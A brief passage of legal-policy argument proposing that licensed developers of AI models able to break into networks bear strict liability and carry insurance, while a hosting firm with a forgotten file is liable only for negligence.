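Under the rule against models that can break into networks, strict liability should supplement the licence, not replace it. Licence holders should carry insurance and pay for any break-in their model carries out, even if they were careful. The small web-hosting firm never brought the forgotten file onto its server for its own purposes, so it should have to compensate a victim only if it was careless.
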